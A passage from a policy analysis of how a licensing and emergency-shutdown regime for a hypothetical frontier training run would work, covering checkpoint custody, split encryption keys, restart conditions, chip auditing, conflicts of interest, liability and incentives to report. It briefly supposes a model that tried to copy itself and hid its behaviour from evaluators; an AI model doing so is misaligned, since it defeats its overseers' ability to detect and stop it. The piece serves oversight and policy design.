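Five minutes is so short that both providers need staff on duty all night to meet the deadline. The licence could give them more time by limiting the speed of the outside connection during training. At one gigabit per second, copying the weights would take almost nine hours. But a full checkpoint of 32 terabytes would then take about three days to reach Cedar, so the two providers would need a separate private link. That link would cost money and be one more thing to disconnect.

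The FRONTIER Act would allow an order to apply only to particular people, purposes or means of access, so the authority does not have to forbid all work on the model. In this case, it lets a few named researchers study the frozen checkpoint on machines with no outside connection, because those researchers have the best chance of finding out what went wrong.

### Who keeps the checkpoints

After 50 days, the checkpoints have taken about $360 million of computing to produce. If only Alder held them, it could resume the run on a third company's machines. If only Birch held them, it would have to guard a dangerous model for a customer that was no longer paying. The authority could store them, but it would become a target for spies, and Alder would worry about its trade secrets.

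Splitting the encryption key seems better. Birch and Cedar each keep an encrypted copy, while Alder and the authority each hold half of the key, so nobody can restart the model alone. Losing either half would make the checkpoints useless, so a court or another trusted body should keep sealed spares. Alder must also declare and surrender any other copies, because the split key would not protect copies made earlier.

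If it would never be safe to return the model to Alder, the state might take it over. Under Avin's chart, a national body or an international consortium could take ownership of a dangerous model and operate it safely, but only after the model has been on the market for some years. A government that took over an unfinished model would probably face a large claim for compensation.

### Suspension, revocation and restart

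The emergency order suspends Alder's licence automatically. Revoking the licence should require either serious misconduct or a danger that nobody can fix. Otherwise Alder could lose a $625 million project because its model behaved in a way no one had predicted.

The FRONTIER Act has a useful list of grounds for revoking a licence, although the list applies to the independent organisations that would check developers' safety work. Such an organisation would lose its licence if its plan was misleading or it seriously failed to follow the plan. It would also lose the licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Under similar rules, Alder would lose its licence for lying about where it kept checkpoints, but could keep the licence if it promptly reported a dangerous result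 and obeyed the order.

To restart, Alder first has to explain what probably caused the behaviour. It then has to show that its remedy works on the frozen checkpoint, in tests that the evaluators designed and Alder has not seen. Finally, all three companies repeat the joint test. This evidence cannot prove that the model is safe. In 2024, Smith called the science of evaluating AI "very much in its infancy", and a model that hid its behaviour once may do so again. The authority could reduce the risk by making Alder go back to a checkpoint from day 40, before the behaviour appeared, and test more often afterwards. Repeating ten days of training would cost $72 million, and the behaviour might still return.

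The authority also needs deadlines. Under the FRONTIER Act, after an urgent report from a verifier, the developer would have seven days to propose corrections and the verifier another seven to assess them. If Alder's authority followed the same timetable and then took the 14 days the Act allows for deciding whether to lift an order, the stop would last 28 days and the idle chips at Birch would cost about $202 million. Alder could recover some of that by using the chips for other permitted work or letting Birch rent them out.

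### After training ends

Suppose Alder restarts, finishes training and moves the model to a third provider, Elm, to serve customers. Elm was not in the shutdown plan and has never taken part in a test. If the training licence ends when training does, the plan ends just when people begin to use the model. Alder's own staff may use it for months before the public does.

A licence that covered the model's whole life would close this gap. Alder would amend the licence to add Elm, as it would for a new provider during training, and Elm would have to pass a test before it received the weights. But the authority would then have to supervise every model in use, including old ones that few people care about. The authority could end the duty for a model once newer public models were clearly more capable.

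A separate release licence, which Belfield also suggests, would let officials examine the model again when they know much more about it. However, neither licence might cover the model between the end of training and the release decision. To prevent this, the law could keep the training licence in force until the authority grants or refuses permission to release, and have it cover internal use in the meantime. A refusal should not end the shutdown duty, since Alder would still have the weights.

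The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours regulating the company instead of the model. One shutdown plan would then stay in force while Alder is trained, used internally and offered to the public. But the plan would be long and change constantly, and suspending the company's licence could stop safe models along with the dangerous one. A company licence would work best if the authority could suspend one project at a time.

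### A developer with its own data centres

If Alder owned Birch, no second company could refuse to start an unlicensed run, or stop the machines if Alder would not.

The licence could require Alder to put a separate team in control of the power and network, let that team contact the authority directly, and protect its members from dismissal for obeying an order. This would cost fairly little, but the team's salaries and careers would still depend on Alder. The authority could instead place its own engineer at each large site. That engineer would be more independent, but would need to know the site well enough to shut it down safely and would be an attractive target for spies to recruit.

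Checking that the machines have stopped is easier. Belfield describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. After a shutdown order, the same check could reveal machines that were still running. If Alder secretly kept 1,000 of its 100,000 chips busy, the chance of finding at least one by testing 300 would be

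1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

This assumes that busy chips cannot respond in time and that Alder has declared all its chips. Finding undeclared chips would still require inspections. Some chips would also fail because of faults, so the auditor would have to investigate each failure before accusing anybody.

### A provider with shares in the developer

Birch might own shares in Alder, as some of Anthropic's hosts do in Anthropic, which could make it too slow to stop the run. If Birch also trained models that compete with Alder's, it could be too quick to stop the run.

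The strictest remedy would be to forbid hosts and developers from having a financial interest in each other. The FRONTIER Act would apply this rule to large developers and the auditors who check that they follow their safety plans. For hosts, the rule would force Anthropic to buy out the hosts that have invested in it or give up much of its computing. There are too few large providers for this to be practical.

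A less burdensome option is to require developers to disclose their owners. The FRONTIER Act would require a large private developer to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or has done so in the past five years. But a developer listed on a stock exchange would have to name only owners of 50 per cent or more. If Alder went public, it would no longer have to disclose Birch's 15 per cent stake, even though Birch's conflict of interest would be the same. The licensing authority should ask both private and listed developers to disclose stakes of 5 per cent or more.

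Disclosure alone will not make Birch act. The law can reduce the conflict by requiring Birch to obey any valid order, and by requiring at least one fallback that Birch does not control, such as the owner of the building. Birch would still have some discretion in emergencies it noticed before the authority did. It should have to record its reasons for stopping or not stopping, so that an investigator can later judge whether it acted for safety or for profit.

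### When two authorities disagree

Alder answers to a licensing authority and an emergency authority. A single agency with both powers would avoid conflicting orders and keep all the records in one place. But officials who have approved a run may be slow to admit a mistake, which is a good reason to give someone else the power to stop it.

With two authorities, the simplest rule is that an order to stop overrides a permission to run. Both authorities then have to agree before Alder restarts. This is safe and easy for a night-shift engineer at Birch to follow, but it lets either authority hold up the project indefinitely. A court or a senior minister should settle any disagreement within a fixed time, and the run should stay stopped until then.

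The authorities might also disagree about what to do with the model. ControlAI's regulator could delete a system that broke its prohibitions, whereas the Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the weights and operating records after receiving an emergency order. If Alder obeyed a deletion order first, investigators would lose their best evidence. Deletion should therefore wait until the investigation is over and a court has approved it.

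In the United States, the FRONTIER Act could create another conflict because it would make its own emergency procedure exclusive. If Congress later created a training licence without mentioning that procedure, the licensing agency could probably still suspend a developer for using an undeclared site. But it could not suspend a developer over a checkpoint that had become dangerous, and the developer could sue if the agency tried.

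The choice of agency also matters. Smith suggests the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls, or the Energy Department, which runs large computing centres and knows how to handle nuclear secrets, though a new commission is also possible. Smith thinks the agency's speed may matter most, because a five-minute time limit achieves little if officials take a week to decide to use it.

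### Paying for a mistaken shutdown

If the evaluator misread its test on day 50 and the authority lifts the order a week later, Alder will have paid Birch about $50 million and Cedar about $10 million for idle machines. It will also have fallen a week behind its competitors, which may cost it more than those payments.

Alder should not be able to sue Birch or Cedar for obeying a valid order, because fear of a lawsuit would make them hesitate. Birch should remain liable for its own mistakes, such as switching off the wrong customer. A levy on licences could pay for a fund to compensate for the authority's mistakes. With 20 licensed runs a year, a levy of $3 million per run would cover one mistake of this size annually and add about half a per cent to the cost of a run like Alder's. The fund could afford this only if it paid for idle machines and not for lost profits, so Alder would still bear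 part of the loss.

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over losses "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", except those over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A verifier that missed a danger would therefore face little legal risk, but one that raised a false alarm might face more, because no catastrophe would have happened and the protection might not apply. A verifier could lose its licence for missing a danger, which partly offsets this imbalance, but the law should also protect verifiers that report a danger in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

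### Would Alder report a problem?

Suppose instead that only Alder's own staff had seen the model try to copy itself. If Alder reports it, a 28-day stop costs $202 million. If it says nothing and the authority finds out, Alder loses its licence and the $625 million it will have spent on the run. Purely on these figures, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above

202 ÷ 625 ≈ 32 per cent.

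Fines of the size now before Congress would do little to change this. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million a day, or $37 million for the rest of Alder's run. The calculation leaves out Alder's reputation, its staff's consciences and the damage the model might do, which are all reasons to report. It also leaves out a reason to stay silent, since Alder might lose its lead over competitors during a stop.

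A faster review would help most. If the authority finished in a week, reporting would cost Alder about $50 million, and it would be better off reporting whenever the chance of discovery was above 8 per cent. But the authority would need more staff, and a quick review is more likely to miss something.

The authority can also make discovery more likely. If Alder's system automatically sends every tenth checkpoint to outside evaluators, Alder cannot choose which results they see. Whistleblower protection would let staff report without going through their managers. But sharing checkpoints means more people handle the weights, so the evaluators need security as good as Alder's.

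A third approach is to reward honesty. The Kill Switch Act would require the Homeland Security Secretary to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, and would not count a trivial violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A licensing law could go further and forbid revoking a licence on the basis of a developer's prompt report. It should still allow suspension, because an honest report does not make a dangerous model safer. The protection should also end a few days after the developer discovers the problem, or Alder could hide a problem for months and report it just before an inspection.

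Developers sometimes report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the European AI Office and the public about its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. But OpenAI had no training licence to lose, and Hugging Face might have noticed the attack anyway. A licensed developer would be under much more pressure to keep quiet about a problem that only its own staff had seen.

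### Other customers in the building

Birch's building also holds 20,000 chips used by other customers, including a hospital group that reads scans with AI. If Alder or Birch ends the jobs by software, the other customers notice nothing. If somebody has to cut the power as the last fallback, these customers may lose their service with a few minutes' warning.

*Mapping AI Policy* argues that measures early in the supply chain are blunt because the companies there know little about how people use AI. Measures closer to the user can be more precise, but then somebody has to monitor what users do. Birch could protect the hospital better if it knew which customers provided essential services. It can ask them when they sign up, without looking at their data.

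The licence could also require separate power and network circuits for Alder's machines, so that even the crudest stop would affect only Alder. This should add little to the cost of a new building. In an older one, Birch might have to rewire whole halls, and it could no longer move spare machines freely between Alder and other customers. If separation is too expensive, Birch should at least warn its other customers before the run begins and offer them backup machines elsewhere. The hospital group should move before day one, since it would have no time to move during an emergency.
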